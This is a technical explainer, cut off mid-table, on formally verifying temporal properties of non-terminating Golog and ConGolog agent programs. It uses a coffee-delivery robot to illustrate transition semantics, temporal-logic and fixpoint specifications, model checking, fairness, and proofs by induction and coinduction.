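# Verifying Temporal Properties of Non-Terminating Golog Programs

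## What a non-terminating Golog program is and what it means to verify one

Golog is a programming language for robots and other agents. Its basic instructions are actions in the world, such as picking up a cup of coffee, and the programmer describes in logic when each action is possible and what it changes. ConGolog extends Golog with concurrent processes. Many programs in both languages never terminate, since a robot that serves an office can always receive another request. Verifying such a program means proving, before the robot starts, that the program's runs meet a requirement, for example that the robot never picks up a second cup while it holds one, or that it eventually serves everyone who asks.

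De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter first treated the problem in *Non-terminating processes in the situation calculus* (2019), which had circulated as an unpublished workshop manuscript since 1997. Their example is a coffee-delivery robot that takes requests from a queue. In *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008) reduced the example to two changeable facts and five actions, with room for two requests in the queue. This smaller version is enough to show every part of the method.

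### The robot's action theory

The situation calculus is a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions. The constant S0 stands for the history in which nothing has happened yet, and do(a, s) for the history s extended by the action a. Once Sue has asked for coffee and the robot has selected her request, the situation is

```
do(selectRequest(sue), do(requestCoffee(sue), S0))
```

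with the earliest action innermost. Two different histories may leave the office in exactly the same condition, and they are still two situations. Facts that vary from situation to situation are called fluents. The robot has two of them. HoldingCoffee is true or false. The fluent queue has a term as its value: list(e, e) is the empty queue, list(sue, e) a queue in which only Sue is waiting, and list(sue, joe) a full one.

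A basic action theory collects the axioms for a domain. It begins with an initial database, here two sentences:

```
¬HoldingCoffee        Empty(queue)
```

At the start the robot holds no coffee and nobody is waiting. Next comes the precondition axiom, which applies in every situation. Claßen and Lakemeyer write it as a single disjunction over all actions. Split up by action, it amounts to this, for every person p:

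```
Poss(wait)               ≡   ⊤  (always true)
Poss(requestCoffee(p))   ≡   ¬Full(queue)
Poss(selectRequest(p))   ≡   IsFirst(queue, p)
Poss(pickupCoffee)       ≡   ¬HoldingCoffee
Poss(bringCoffee(p))     ≡   HoldingCoffee
```

These lines mean that waiting is always possible and that a person can send a request whenever the queue has a free place. The robot can select only the request at the front, pick up coffee only with empty hands, and deliver only when it has a cup. The last line puts no condition on p, so the theory allows the robot to bring Sue's coffee to someone who never asked for any. Only the program prevents this, so correctness depends on both the theory and the program.

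The effects of actions go into successor state axioms, one for each fluent. Claßen and Lakemeyer use a modal notation without situation terms, in which [a]HoldingCoffee means that HoldingCoffee is true after a. In the classical notation their axiom for this fluent becomes

```
HoldingCoffee(do(a, s)) ≡   a = pickupCoffee
                          ∨ (HoldingCoffee(s) ∧ ¬∃p. a = bringCoffee(p))
```

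After an action, the robot holds coffee if and only if the action was picking coffee up, or the robot already held coffee and the action was not a delivery. The "only if" part also covers actions that don't affect the coffee. Without it, the programmer would have to write separate frame axioms, stating for example that waiting does not make the robot lose its coffee and that a request does not give it any. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000), in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, put the number of frame axioms at around 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. That is about twenty for this robot, compared with two successor state axioms. The axiom for the queue has the same form: a request adds a name in the first free place, a selection removes the front name and moves the other one up, and no other action changes the queue. Unique names axioms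 complete the theory by ensuring that, for instance, wait and pickupCoffee are different actions.

### Building the program

The control program is short:

```
loop:
   if ¬Empty(queue)
      then πp. ( selectRequest(p); pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(p) )
      else wait
```

Underneath it lie seven constructs:

```
t            perform the action t
φ?           go on only if φ holds now
δ1 ; δ2      do δ1, then δ2
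δ1 | δ2      do one of the two
πx. δ        choose some object x and do δ with it
δ*           repeat δ any number of times, possibly none
δ1 ‖ δ2      run both, interleaving their steps
```

Conditionals and loops are abbreviations. "If φ then δ1 else δ2" stands for (φ?; δ1) | (¬φ?; δ2), where only one of the two tests can succeed at a time. "While φ do δ" stands for (φ?; δ)*; ¬φ?. The infinite loop is the special case in which φ is the constant truth ⊤, which gives (⊤?; δ)*; ¬⊤?. The star alone would let the robot stop after any number of rounds, but the test after it can never succeed, so the program can never terminate and the robot can only continue with another round.

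Choice, pick and iteration leave some decisions in a Golog program open. When an interpreter executes the program, it looks for one sequence of actions that is a legal run, and it may make these decisions in any way that leads to one. Proving that the robot always behaves well requires considering every way of making them.

Requests are exogenous actions: the environment performs them, and the program has no control over when. Claßen and Lakemeyer add an axiom that declares which actions are of this kind, Exo(a) ≡ ∃p. a = requestCoffee(p), and then turn the environment into a second endless process:

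```
δexo  =  loop: πa. ( Exo(a)?; a )
```

This process picks any action, checks that it is exogenous and performs it. The program to be verified is the robot's program interleaved with this one, δcoffee ‖ δexo. Actions happen one at a time, and either process may perform the next one. Even when both can act, they need not take turns, so one may run indefinitely while the other does nothing. The 1997 treatment has no second process. Instead, an exogenous action can change the configuration while leaving the program unchanged, and extra axioms govern when such actions occur. For instance, an axiom can require that every evolution reaches a point at which somebody may ask for coffee.

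ConGolog also has constructs that the coffee robot does not need, such as processes with different priorities and interrupts that fire when a condition becomes true.

### From whole runs to single steps

The original definition of Golog explains a program by a relation Do(δ, s, s′), which holds if some complete execution of δ leads from s to s′. For a sequence, Do(δ1; δ2, s, s′) requires an intermediate situation s″ with Do(δ1, s, s″) and Do(δ2, s″, s′). For a test, Do(φ?, s, s′) requires that φ holds in s and that s′ = s. Applied to the infinite loop, these clauses give

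```
Do(loop: δ, s, s′)  ≡  ∃s″. Do((⊤?; δ)*, s, s″) ∧ ¬⊤ ∧ s″ = s′
```

and the middle conjunct is false. So no s′ whatever stands in the relation, no matter what δ is. The coffee robot, a robot that pours the coffee on the floor and a robot that only waits all receive the same meaning, the empty one. Worse, any statement of the form "after the program, α holds" comes out true, because there is no "after" that could refute it. "After the program everyone has coffee" and "after the program nobody has coffee" are both theorems.

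The remedy is to define single steps in place of complete executions. A configuration is a pair: the program that remains to be executed, and the situation reached so far. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) holds if one step can lead from the configuration (δ, s) to (δ′, s′), and Final(δ, s) holds if the program may legally stop in (δ, s). De Giacomo and colleagues define both by one axiom per construct in the ConGolog paper. Write (δ, s) → (δ′, s′) for Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′), and nil for the empty program. The axioms that carry most of the weight, those for actions, sequences and concurrent pairs, then allow these steps and no others:

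```
from (a, s)          to (nil, do(a, s))    when Poss(a, s)

from (δ1 ; δ2, s)    to (γ ; δ2, s′)       when (δ1, s) → (γ, s′)
                     to (γ, s′)            when Final(δ1, s) and (δ2, s) → (γ, s′)

from (δ1 ‖ δ2, s)    to (γ ‖ δ2, s′)       when (δ1, s) → (γ, s′)
                     to (δ1 ‖ γ, s′)       when (δ2, s) → (γ, s′)
```

An action can take a step if it is possible, after which nothing remains to be executed. A sequence can take a step in its first part, or in its second part once the first may stop. A concurrent pair can take a step in either part, leaving the other unchanged. Final never holds for an action still to be executed, always holds for an iteration, and holds for a sequence or a concurrent pair when it holds for both parts.

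A terminating execution is then a finite chain of steps that ends in a final configuration, and De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the old Do on every Golog program. An endless execution is an infinite chain of steps and needs no special treatment. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) still introduces ConGolog through Trans and Final.

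Papers differ on whether a test is a step of its own, and this can change the result of verification. In the 1997 and 2000 semantics, a test is a separate step that changes the remaining program but not the situation, so another process can act between a test and the action it guards. If the robot's conditional unfolds into Empty(queue)? followed by wait, Sue's request can arrive between the two, and the robot waits even though she has just made a request. The ConGolog paper avoids this with synchronized versions of "if" and "while", in which the test and the first action of the branch form one indivisible step. Claßen and Lakemeyer have no test steps. They treat a test as a condition on the next action, so every transition is a physical action. They also omit preconditions from the basic step rule and enforce them by putting a test Poss(t)? before each action t.

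Under these rules, a run of the robot may begin as follows. The column for the remaining program omits δexo, which is always present and unchanged.

| Step | Action | Robot's remaining program | queue | HoldingCoffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | δcoffee | list(e, e) | false |
| 1 | requestCoffee(sue) | δcoffee | list(sue, e) | false |
| 2 | selectRequest(sue) | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(sue); δcoffee | list(e, e) | false |
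| 3 | requestCoffee(joe) | pickupCoffee; bringCoffee(sue); δcoffee | list(joe, e) | false |
| 4 | pickupCoffee | bringCoffee(sue); δcoffee | list(joe, e) | true |

The robot could also have waited at the start, but in this run the environment moves first. Step 2 requires the test ¬Empty(queue) to hold, which it does. The pick operator could then in principle choose anyone for p, but the precondition of selectRequest allows only the person at the front of the queue, who is Sue. Her name replaces p in the remaining program, so Joe's request at step 3 cannot change who gets this coffee. After step 4 the robot's next move is bringCoffee(sue), which returns it to δcoffee with Joe at the front of the queue.

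The robot's remaining program always has one of three forms: the whole loop, a pickup and a delivery followed by the loop, or just a delivery followed by the loop. But the situation grows with every action.

### The verification problem

A basic action theory usually allows more than one possible state of affairs, because the sentences in its initial database may leave some facts undetermined. A world fixes the truth of every fluent after every finite sequence of actions, and a world that satisfies all the axioms is a model of the theory. In each model, the program generates a transition system consisting of the configurations it can reach and the steps between them.

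Zarrieß and Claßen (2016), in *Decidable Verification of Golog Programs over Non-Local Effect Actions*, define the verification problem on this basis. Given a theory D, a program δ and a temporal formula Φ, which expresses a condition on whole runs, Φ is valid in the program if and only if

```
for every world w with w ⊨ D:   Φ holds at the start of the transition system of δ in w
```

Φ itself contains a second quantification, over either all runs or some run. Claßen and Lakemeyer give an example of each for the coffee robot. The service property says that on all runs, whenever a person requests coffee, the robot later selects that person's request. The idling property says that on some run the robot never selects any request. Both are valid, and they do not conflict, because the robot can idle for ever only if nobody requests coffee.

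The interleaving does not guarantee the robot a turn, but the service property still holds because the queue is limited. This limit takes the place of a fairness assumption. Once Sue's name is in the queue, the environment can add at most one more name before the queue is full, and after that only the robot can act. The robot cannot take the waiting branch, so it finishes its current delivery and takes the front request, which is either Sue's or the one ahead of hers. With an unlimited queue, the environment could keep sending requests forever, and the robot would never move.

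Suppose the programmer knows only that the queue is not full at the start, and writes ¬Full(queue) instead of Empty(queue). The initial database then has a model in which nobody is waiting and, for each possible person n, a model in which the queue is list(n, e). The idling property is true in the model with the empty queue. It is false in all the others because the robot cannot wait while n is in the queue, and only one more request fits before the next move has to be a selection. So neither the idling property nor its negation is valid. Checking a single fully described system always shows a property to be true or false, but here "not verified" may mean that the program misbehaves, or only that the axioms do not determine what it does.

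Leaving out ¬HoldingCoffee causes a more serious problem, because it allows a model in which the robot starts with a cup in its hand. When Sue asks for coffee, the robot selects her request but cannot execute the next instruction, pickupCoffee, because it already holds coffee. The robot's process stops, and once further requests fill the queue, no action is possible. In their 2008 definition, Claßen and Lakemeyer count as runs only finite sequences that end in a final configuration and infinite sequences that never reach one. This excludes the jammed sequence, which is finite but does not end in a final configuration. The only runs left are those on which nobody ever asks for coffee, so the service property is trivially true in this model. Zarrieß and Claßen instead extend a jammed run by repeating forever a special failure action that makes a fluent called Fail true. The jammed run then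 counts, and the service property is false, as it should be, because the people left in the queue are never selected. What "verified" means in a result therefore depends on which of the two conventions it uses.

### Model checking, and why it does not apply directly

Engineers answer such questions about hardware circuits and communication protocols by model checking. The input is a finite transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, the steps between them, and a list of the basic facts true in each state. An algorithm then computes which states satisfy the temporal formula, and it always terminates because there are finitely many states.

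The coffee robot yields such a system if we track only how many people are in the queue, not who they are. The robot's remaining program can take three forms and the queue can have three lengths, which gives nine states, all reachable. To check the idling property, we remove every step that selects a request, then look for states from which a run can still continue forever.

1. The state "whole loop to do, two waiting" has no step left, since a further request does not fit and selecting is out. Delete it.
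2. Now "whole loop, one waiting" has no successor any more, and neither has "delivery to do, two waiting". Delete both.
3. "Delivery, one waiting" and "pickup and delivery, two waiting" follow.
4. "Pickup and delivery, one waiting" goes last.
5. A fifth pass finds nothing more to delete.

Three states survive, precisely those with an empty queue. The initial state is among them, so the idling property holds.

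Bisimulation justifies drawing conclusions about the real robot from a system with nine states. A bisimulation pairs the states of one transition system with states of another so that paired states agree on the basic facts, and whenever either system can take a step from a paired state, the other can take a matching step so that the resulting states are also paired. If their initial states are paired, the two systems satisfy the same temporal formulas built from those facts. We can pair each configuration of the robot with the state that has the same shape of program and the same queue length. This pairing is a bisimulation because the same kinds of action are possible whoever is in the queue, and they change its length in the same way.

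The match preserves only what the basic facts express, and here those facts include no names. Checking the service property requires following Sue's request through the queue, so the states must record whether each place holds Sue, somebody else or nobody, and whose coffee the robot is fetching. It also requires an argument that Sue can stand for everyone.

Golog makes this harder in two ways, the first of which is the number of objects. The logic of Claßen and Lakemeyer has infinitely many names for people, any of whom may send a request, so the transition system is infinite even in a single world. Fixing a finite staff of n people makes it finite, but a queue of two places then has 1 + n + n² possible contents, and the remaining program may carry the name of any of the n people. For fifty employees that comes to 257,651 states, whereas nine were enough for the idling property, and the result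 would hold only for an office of exactly fifty. Claßen and Lakemeyer observe more generally that the number of requests in the queue is what matters, and that first-order formulas can express this without listing the people. They also warn that translating a program and its theory by hand into a model checker's input is error-prone, so they verify in the same logic the programmer used to write the robot's actions.

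The other difficulty is the number of possible initial states. Claßen, Liebenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Decidable Verification of Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, point out that a program's steps depend on the world, and that there are infinitely many worlds. In an example by Zarrieß and Claßen, an agent moves virtual machines between servers. The theory's initial axioms mention one process, which runs on the virtual machine vm and is not available, but they leave open how many other processes run there and whether the first server is overloaded. The theory still entails that every process on vm is available once the agent has moved vm to the second server, because that server is not overloaded. Establishing this requires a proof from the axioms, because vm could be running any number of processes and the initial states therefore cannot all be enumerated.

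Reducing the problem to ordinary model checking would therefore require a finite system bisimilar to the program's behaviour in each world, with finitely many such systems covering all the worlds. Some programs don't allow this reduction, and Zarrieß and Claßen prove that verification is undecidable even when every action in the program is ground, meaning that its arguments are all named constants. Research has moved from proofs by hand to an automatic procedure that may never stop, and then to restricted classes of programs for which verification is guaranteed to produce an answer. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) reviews this progression.

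## Writing the requirement as a temporal formula

Proofs and verification algorithms work on formulas, so the programmer has to translate each English requirement into one. Three requirements for the coffee robot serve as examples. The service property is that the robot eventually selects every request, the idling property is that on some run it never selects any, and the waiting property is that it never waits while somebody is in the queue.

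### Operators on runs and on programs

ESG, the logic that Claßen and Lakemeyer designed for Golog programs, has temporal operators that describe a single run from some point onwards:

```
Xφ         φ holds after the next action
φ U ψ      ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every point until then
Fφ         φ holds now or later                  (short for ⊤ U φ)
Gφ         φ holds now and at every later point  (short for ¬F¬φ)
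```

Two more operators connect such a condition to a program δ:

```
[[δ]]φ     φ holds on all runs of δ
⟨⟨δ⟩⟩φ     φ holds on some run of δ              (short for ¬[[δ]]¬φ)
```

The special fluent Occ(t) holds when t was the last action. If δ is the robot's program running alongside its environment, the three requirements become

```
service    [[δ]] G( Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p)) )
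idling     ⟨⟨δ⟩⟩ G ¬∃p. Occ(selectRequest(p))
waiting    [[δ]] G( Occ(wait) ⊃ Empty(queue) )
```

where ⊃ means "implies" and the free variable p stands for any person. The inner part of the service formula requires that if Sue has just asked for coffee, the robot selects her request at some later point. G extends this to every point of a run, and δ to every run. Without the G, the formula would concern only the start, when no action has occurred yet, and it would be true of any robot at all.

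Even with the G, the formula is weaker than the English requirement. If Sue asks twice before the robot selects her request, a single selection satisfies the formula for both requests, so a robot that dropped duplicate requests would still pass. The formula also doesn't require the robot to deliver coffee after selecting a request. To require delivery, a programmer can write bringCoffee(p) in place of selectRequest(p).

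The waiting formula is true because the program allows wait only when the queue is empty, and waiting does not change the queue. It would be false under a semantics with separate test steps.

The waiting property is a safety property because any violation occurs after finitely many actions, at the first wait with somebody in the queue. The service property is a liveness property, since no finite part of a run can violate it while the selection may still come. The idling property is a claim that a certain run exists, so it is neither a safety property nor a liveness property.

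### The same requirements as fixpoints

De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter express such requirements without temporal operators by defining sets of configurations in second-order logic. One such set, Z, contains the configurations from which all runs reach a condition ψ. A configuration belongs to Z if ψ holds there, or if it has a next step and every next step leads into Z.

This definition is circular, and more than one set may satisfy it. Consider a robot that only waits, with no environment, and let ψ be "the robot has just selected a request". Each configuration has exactly one successor, and ψ never holds. The empty set satisfies the definition, but so does the set of all configurations, since each configuration qualifies if its successor does. Only the empty set is correct, because this robot never selects anything. "Eventually" therefore needs the smallest solution, the least fixpoint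 (μ). "Always" needs the largest, the greatest fixpoint (ν), because a run that never breaks a condition has kept it, even though it never finishes doing so. The nine-state check of the idling property computed a greatest fixpoint by starting from all states and deleting the unsuitable ones.

For a definition of the form Z(x) ≡ Φ(Z, x), both solutions exist if every occurrence of Z in Φ lies under an even number of negations. Second-order logic can define them directly:

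```
x is in the least fixpoint      ≡  ∀P. ( ∀y.(Φ(P, y) ⊃ P(y))  ⊃  P(x) )
x is in the greatest fixpoint   ≡  ∃P. ( ∀y.(P(y) ⊃ Φ(P, y))  ∧  P(x) )
```

To show that a configuration is in a greatest fixpoint, it is enough to find one set P that contains the configuration and whose members all satisfy Φ(P, y).

De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter give four patterns. They are easier to read in the notation of De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *Verifying ConGolog Programs on Bounded Situation Calculus Theories*, where ⟨−⟩Z means that some next step leads into Z and [−]Z that every next step does:

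```
some run reaches ψ           μZ. ψ ∨ ⟨−⟩Z
all runs reach ψ             μZ. ψ ∨ (⟨−⟩⊤ ∧ [−]Z)
some run always keeps ψ      νZ. ψ ∧ ⟨−⟩Z
all runs always keep ψ       νZ. ψ ∧ [−]Z
```

The part ⟨−⟩⊤ means that at least one next step exists. With Occ as before, the three requirements are now

```
service    ∀p. νZ. ( Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃
                        μY. (Occ(selectRequest(p)) ∨ (⟨−⟩⊤ ∧ [−]Y)) )  ∧  [−]Z
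idling     νZ. ¬∃p. Occ(selectRequest(p))  ∧  ⟨−⟩Z
waiting    νZ. ( Occ(wait) ⊃ Empty(queue) )  ∧  [−]Z
```

The service property nests one pattern inside another by requiring that, at every reachable configuration where p has just asked, all runs reach a selection of p. The inner μ starts from whatever remains of the program at that point. The ESG operator δ instead always starts the program δ from the beginning, so writing δF in place of F inside the service formula changes its meaning. Suppose the robot is carrying Ann's coffee when Joe joins the queue behind Sue. The inner δ then starts the loop again with the cup still in the robot's hand. In that run, the robot selects Sue, cannot pick up another coffee, and jams before it reaches Joe. If jammed runs count, the nested formula is false even though the actual robot works correctly.

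### What the different logics can express

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has only the operators on single runs, and a program satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do. The service and waiting properties have this form. The idling property does not, but its negation, that the robot eventually selects somebody on every run, does. For one fully described office, refuting the negation proves that an idle run exists. If the axioms do not fully specify the initial state, a refutation shows only that an idle run exists in at least one of the possible offices.

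In computation tree logic (CTL), every temporal operator carries a quantifier over runs, A for all and E for some. The idling property becomes EG ¬∃p. Occ(selectRequest(p)), and the service property becomes AG(… ⊃ AF …). CTL can also express what remains possible at each point, which LTL cannot. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, describe a warehouse where items arrive at a dock and a robot moves them between storage locations or ships them out. Their formula AG EF ¬∃x∃l. At(x, l) means that, whatever has happened so far, it is still possible to empty the warehouse.

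A small example by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues shows the difference. Let action a make a fluent P true and action b make it false, and compare (a; a) | (a; b) with a; (a | b). Both programs can perform exactly the sequences aa and ab, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas. But the first program's first step determines whether P ends up true, while the second program leaves that choice until its second step. The formula ⟨−⟩[−]P ∧ ⟨−⟩[−]¬P, which requires one first step that guarantees P and another that guarantees ¬P, is therefore true only of the first program.

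CTL in turn cannot express a condition such as "on every run where the robot acts infinitely often, it serves Sue", which combines several temporal operators under a single quantifier over runs. CTL* allows both kinds of formula, and the mu-calculus can express everything that all three logics can. However, its formulas are harder to read, as the nested service formula above shows. Other variants suit other tasks. For example, *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) uses metric temporal logic, whose operators can have time limits such as "within ten minutes".

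This ranking leaves out how the logics treat objects. The service property must follow one person from her request to a later selection, and only some first-order versions of these logics allow this. ESG does, since a quantifier over p can stand outside G and F, and so do the second-order formulas of De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter. Zarrieß and Claßen's *Verifying CTL∗ Properties of GOLOG Programs over Local-Effect Actions* uses a CTL* whose basic conditions are closed sentences. This logic can express "somebody is waiting now, and later nobody is" or a requirement about Sue by name, but not "whoever is waiting now will get a turn". The mu-calculus for ConGolog programs has the same restriction.

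The warehouse logic lies in between. It lets a formula follow an object for as long as the object remains live, meaning that some fluent still holds of it. The requirement that any item in the warehouse can stay there until the robot ships it is expressible:

```
νZ. ( ∀x. (∃l. At(x, l)) ⊃ μY. (¬∃l. At(x, l) ∨ (LIVE(x) ∧ ⟨−⟩Y)) )  ∧  [−]Z
```

A formula can follow an object only while some fluent mentions it, so it cannot express the requirement that a shipped item can come back after it has left. Similarly, a formula could follow Sue while her name is in the queue but not until her coffee arrives, because selecting her request removes her from the queue, and from then on only the remaining program contains her name. The programmer can fix this by adding a fluent Serving(p) that selectRequest(p) makes true and bringCoffee(p) makes false. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi describe a more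 general solution that uses a fixed number of "registers", fluents that each store one tuple of objects until an action clears them.

### Formulas with the wrong scope or no content

A formula may quantify over the wrong set of action sequences. ESG has an operator □ for "after any sequence of actions whatever", including sequences that the preconditions forbid. The warehouse logic covers all executable sequences, and δ only those that the program can produce. The results differ even for simple safety properties of the coffee robot:

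| Requirement | Any sequence | Executable sequences | Runs of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pick up a coffee while holding one | false | true | true |
| Never wait while somebody is in the queue | false | false | true |

The precondition of pickupCoffee enforces the first requirement, but only the program enforces the second, because the theory allows wait at any time. If a safety property holds for all executable sequences, it holds for every program over that theory, so the programmer doesn't need to analyze the program. If some executable sequence violates the property, the program may still be correct. For claims that some run exists, the inference goes from the program to the theory. An idle run of the program is also an idle executable sequence, but the theory may allow an idle sequence that the program rules out.

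A requirement about the end of a program that never ends is vacuous in these logics, as it is under the relation Do. Examples are the ESG formula [δ]α, which means "α holds after every complete execution of δ", and the mu-calculus formula νZ.(Final ⊃ φ) ∧ [−]Z, which requires φ whenever the program may stop. To state a requirement about the end of each round, the programmer can attach the condition to an action that recurs, as in δG(Occ(bringCoffee(p)) ⊃ ¬HoldingCoffee).

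Blocked runs cause a similar problem, since [−]Z is automatically true where no next step exists. The program pickupCoffee; pickupCoffee therefore satisfies μZ. Final ∨ [−]Z, the formula De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues give for termination on all runs, even though the second action is impossible and the program never reaches a final configuration. The conjunct ⟨−⟩⊤ in the pattern "all runs reach ψ" prevents this error. The pattern "all runs always keep ψ" has no such conjunct, so a robot that jams at its first step satisfies every safety property that holds at the start.

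The original coffee-robot example contains a jam of this kind. De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter start the robot at the coffee machine, CM. After the robot selects the first request, its program calls Goto(CM), which begins with the action startGo(CM, CM). The precondition of startGo requires two different locations, so the robot gets stuck there. It never selects another request, so their service property is false under the axioms as printed. A test in Goto for whether the robot is already at its destination would fix this.

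For an endless program it therefore makes sense to also verify νZ. ⟨−⟩⊤ ∧ [−]Z, which requires every reachable configuration to have a next step. This formula fails in the printed example because requests fill the queue and then no step is possible. With an unlimited queue it would hold even while the robot stood still, because the environment could always take another step, so only a liveness formula would detect that the robot was stuck.

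### Starvation and fairness

The limit on the queue guarantees that the smaller robot gets its turn, and counting actions gives a bound on Sue's wait. Suppose the queue has k places and Sue's request goes into place j. The robot may first have to finish a delivery, which takes at most two more actions. It then takes three actions for each of the j − 1 people ahead of Sue and one to select her, which makes at most 3j actions in all. The environment can fill the k − j free places and the j − 1 places that open up as the robot selects the people ahead of her, so it adds at most k − 1 requests. The robot therefore selects Sue within 3j + k − 1 actions. Since j is at most k, this is never more than 4k − 1, which is seven actions for a queue of two and 399 for a queue of a hundred.

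The service property thus holds for every finite k, but the bound grows with k, and an unlimited queue has no bound. The following run is then legal:

```
requestCoffee(sue), requestCoffee(joe), requestCoffee(joe), requestCoffee(joe), …
```

After each of these actions the robot could select Sue, but it never does because the environment always moves first. The service property is therefore false, even though the program contains no mistake.

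A fairness assumption excludes such runs. Weak fairness requires that a process which can act continuously from some point on does act again and again. The robot can always act, whether by waiting, selecting, picking up or delivering, so for this program the assumption reduces to GF RobotActed, where RobotActed means that the last action was one of these four. The corrected requirement is

```
[[δ]] ( GF RobotActed  ⊃  G( Occ(requestCoffee(p)) ⊃ F Occ(selectRequest(p)) ) )
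```

This holds even with an unlimited queue. Later requests go behind Sue, so the robot still needs at most 3j actions to reach her, and on a fair run it eventually performs them. However, any number of requests can arrive in between, so the total number of actions is no longer bounded.

The fairness assumption has to go inside δ. The formula δGF RobotActed ⊃ δG(…) is useless here because its premise, that all runs are fair, is false, which makes the implication true however badly the robot treats Sue.

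The assumption can also go into the theory, since De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter allow axioms on when exogenous actions occur. An axiom that allowed a request only directly after an action by the robot would prevent starvation, but it would also rule out two people asking in quick succession, which is a stronger assumption about the office than fairness.

A finite queue still allows some starvation. Joe may take each free place as soon as it appears, so that Sue never gets a request in. The service property remains true on this run because it covers only requests that occur. Weak fairness does not exclude the run, since Sue's request is repeatedly possible but never stays possible. Strong fairness excludes it by requiring that any action possible infinitely often also occurs infinitely often. But applying strong fairness to requestCoffee(sue) would require Sue to keep ordering coffee forever,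 so the theory would need another fluent for whether she wants any.

Fairness between processes is also not enough when the program makes a choice. Claßen and colleagues give the same service requirement for a robot that collects dirty dishes. In each round, their program picks a room, goes there and loads dishes until none are left. The pick operator lets it choose the same room every time, so a request from another room may go unanswered although the robot never stops working. We can exclude these runs by assuming that the robot does not pass over any room forever, but this still allows the run on which people keep reporting new dirty dishes in the room where the robot is loading. The robot then never finishes that round and never chooses a room again, so meeting the requirement also takes either a limit on how many dishes can arrive during one visit or a different loop in the program.

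## Proving the property by hand or with a proof assistant

The oldest way to verify a non-terminating Golog program is to prove the temporal property as a theorem. This needs no special calculus for programs, because the domain, the program and the property can all be expressed in classical logic. First-order axioms describe the domain, second-order definitions of Trans and Final give the program its meaning, and a fixpoint formula expresses the property. The program is correct if this formula follows from the axioms and definitions. A proof covers every model of the axioms, so the method also works when the programmer doesn't know the initial state completely.

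De Giacomo and colleagues presented the method at a 1997 AAAI workshop. It was the first work on verifying non-terminating programs in the situation calculus. At the time, nobody had an effective technique for doing so, except in the easy case of a finite set of objects known in advance. The workshop had no formal proceedings, so the manuscript remained unpublished for 22 years, although other researchers often cited it. Reiter, a co-author, died in 2002. A revised version appeared online in November 2019 and in the 2020 volume of a journal.

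### Induction and coinduction

The second-order definitions of the two fixpoints can also be used as proof rules. To prove that every member of a least fixpoint has a property P, it is enough to show that Φ(P, y) ⊃ P(y) for all y. This is induction, and induction on the natural numbers is the special case where the least fixpoint is the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. To prove that a configuration is in a greatest fixpoint, it is enough to find a set P that contains it and satisfies P(y) ⊃ Φ(P, y) for all y. This is coinduction, and such a set is called an invariant.

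Proving a liveness property means showing that a configuration belongs to a least fixpoint, which neither rule establishes directly. The usual approach is to find a measure, such as the number of remaining steps, that decreases with every transition and cannot decrease forever.

### The coffee robot of 1997

The original robot has to walk. It fetches coffee at the machine, CM, and carries it to people's offices, and its queue has 100 places. Requests and selections have the same preconditions as in the smaller version. The other four actions are possible under these conditions:

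```
startGo(l1, l2)    l1 ≠ l2, and the robot is at l1 and not already on its way
endGo(l1, l2)      the robot is on its way from l1 to l2
pickupCoffee       the robot is at CM with empty hands
giveCoffee(p)      the robot is at p's office with a cup of coffee
```

The program consists of three procedures:

```
DeliverCoffee:    while True do
                     if ¬isEmpty(queue)
                        then πp. ( selectRequest(p); ServeCoffee(p) )
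                        else True?
ServeCoffee(p):   Goto(CM); pickupCoffee; Goto(office(p)); giveCoffee(p)
Goto(l):          startGo(robotLocation, l); endGo(robotLocation, l)
```

Initially the robot stands at the coffee machine with empty hands, and the queue is empty.

A request can occur only when its precondition holds and a second fluent, DynaPoss, also permits it. The request axiom restricts DynaPoss. For every program δ0 and every configuration reachable from (δ0, S0), it requires

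```
μE. ( ∃p. DynaPoss(requestCoffee(p), s) )  ∨  [−]E
```

In words, every evolution reaches a point where somebody may ask for coffee, though nobody is obliged to.

De Giacomo and colleagues assert three properties of this system without printing proofs: the program never reaches a final configuration, the robot eventually serves every request (Fair), and some infinite run serves nobody (PossiblyAlwaysIdle).

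A short induction proves the first property. The reachable configurations form a least fixpoint, the smallest set that contains the start and is closed under Trans. Consider the set of configurations whose program either is DeliverCoffee or ends in ¬True?, the test after the loop. This set contains the start, and no step leads out of it, because the test at the end never succeeds and so stays in the program. Neither DeliverCoffee nor a program that ends in a test is final, so no reachable configuration is final.

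### An idle run, by coinduction

PossiblyAlwaysIdle is the idling property written as a greatest fixpoint. The proof therefore needs an invariant, and four configurations are enough. Let B be the conditional inside the loop and L the loop (True?; B)*; ¬True?. If we leave out the empty programs that finished steps leave behind, the four configurations and their steps are

```
(DeliverCoffee, S0)   →  (B ; L, S0)       the loop test True? succeeds
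(B ; L, S0)           →  (True? ; L, S0)   isEmpty(queue)? succeeds
(True? ; L, S0)       →  (L, S0)           the "else" branch does nothing
(L, S0)               →  (B ; L, S0)       the loop test succeeds again
```

Each of the four configurations has a successor in the set. The second step is possible because queue(S0) = nil, and the other steps test only the constant True. All four configurations have the situation S0, which is not the result of any action and therefore not of a selection. By coinduction, all four belong to the greatest fixpoint, including the first, as claimed.

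The proof uses one fact about the initial state and no assumption about when people may ask for coffee, but it depends heavily on the semantics. The run consists entirely of tests, so the situation never moves beyond S0. Under a semantics without separate test steps, this robot would have no idle run. It has no wait action, so without selections only requests remain, and the queue holds at most 100 of them.

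### Why the fairness claim fails

The jam on the first delivery, mentioned earlier, comes about in these steps:

```
                            queue     next instruction of the robot
(start)                     nil       True?
requestCoffee(sue)          [sue]     True?
True?, ¬isEmpty(queue)?     [sue]     selectRequest(sue)
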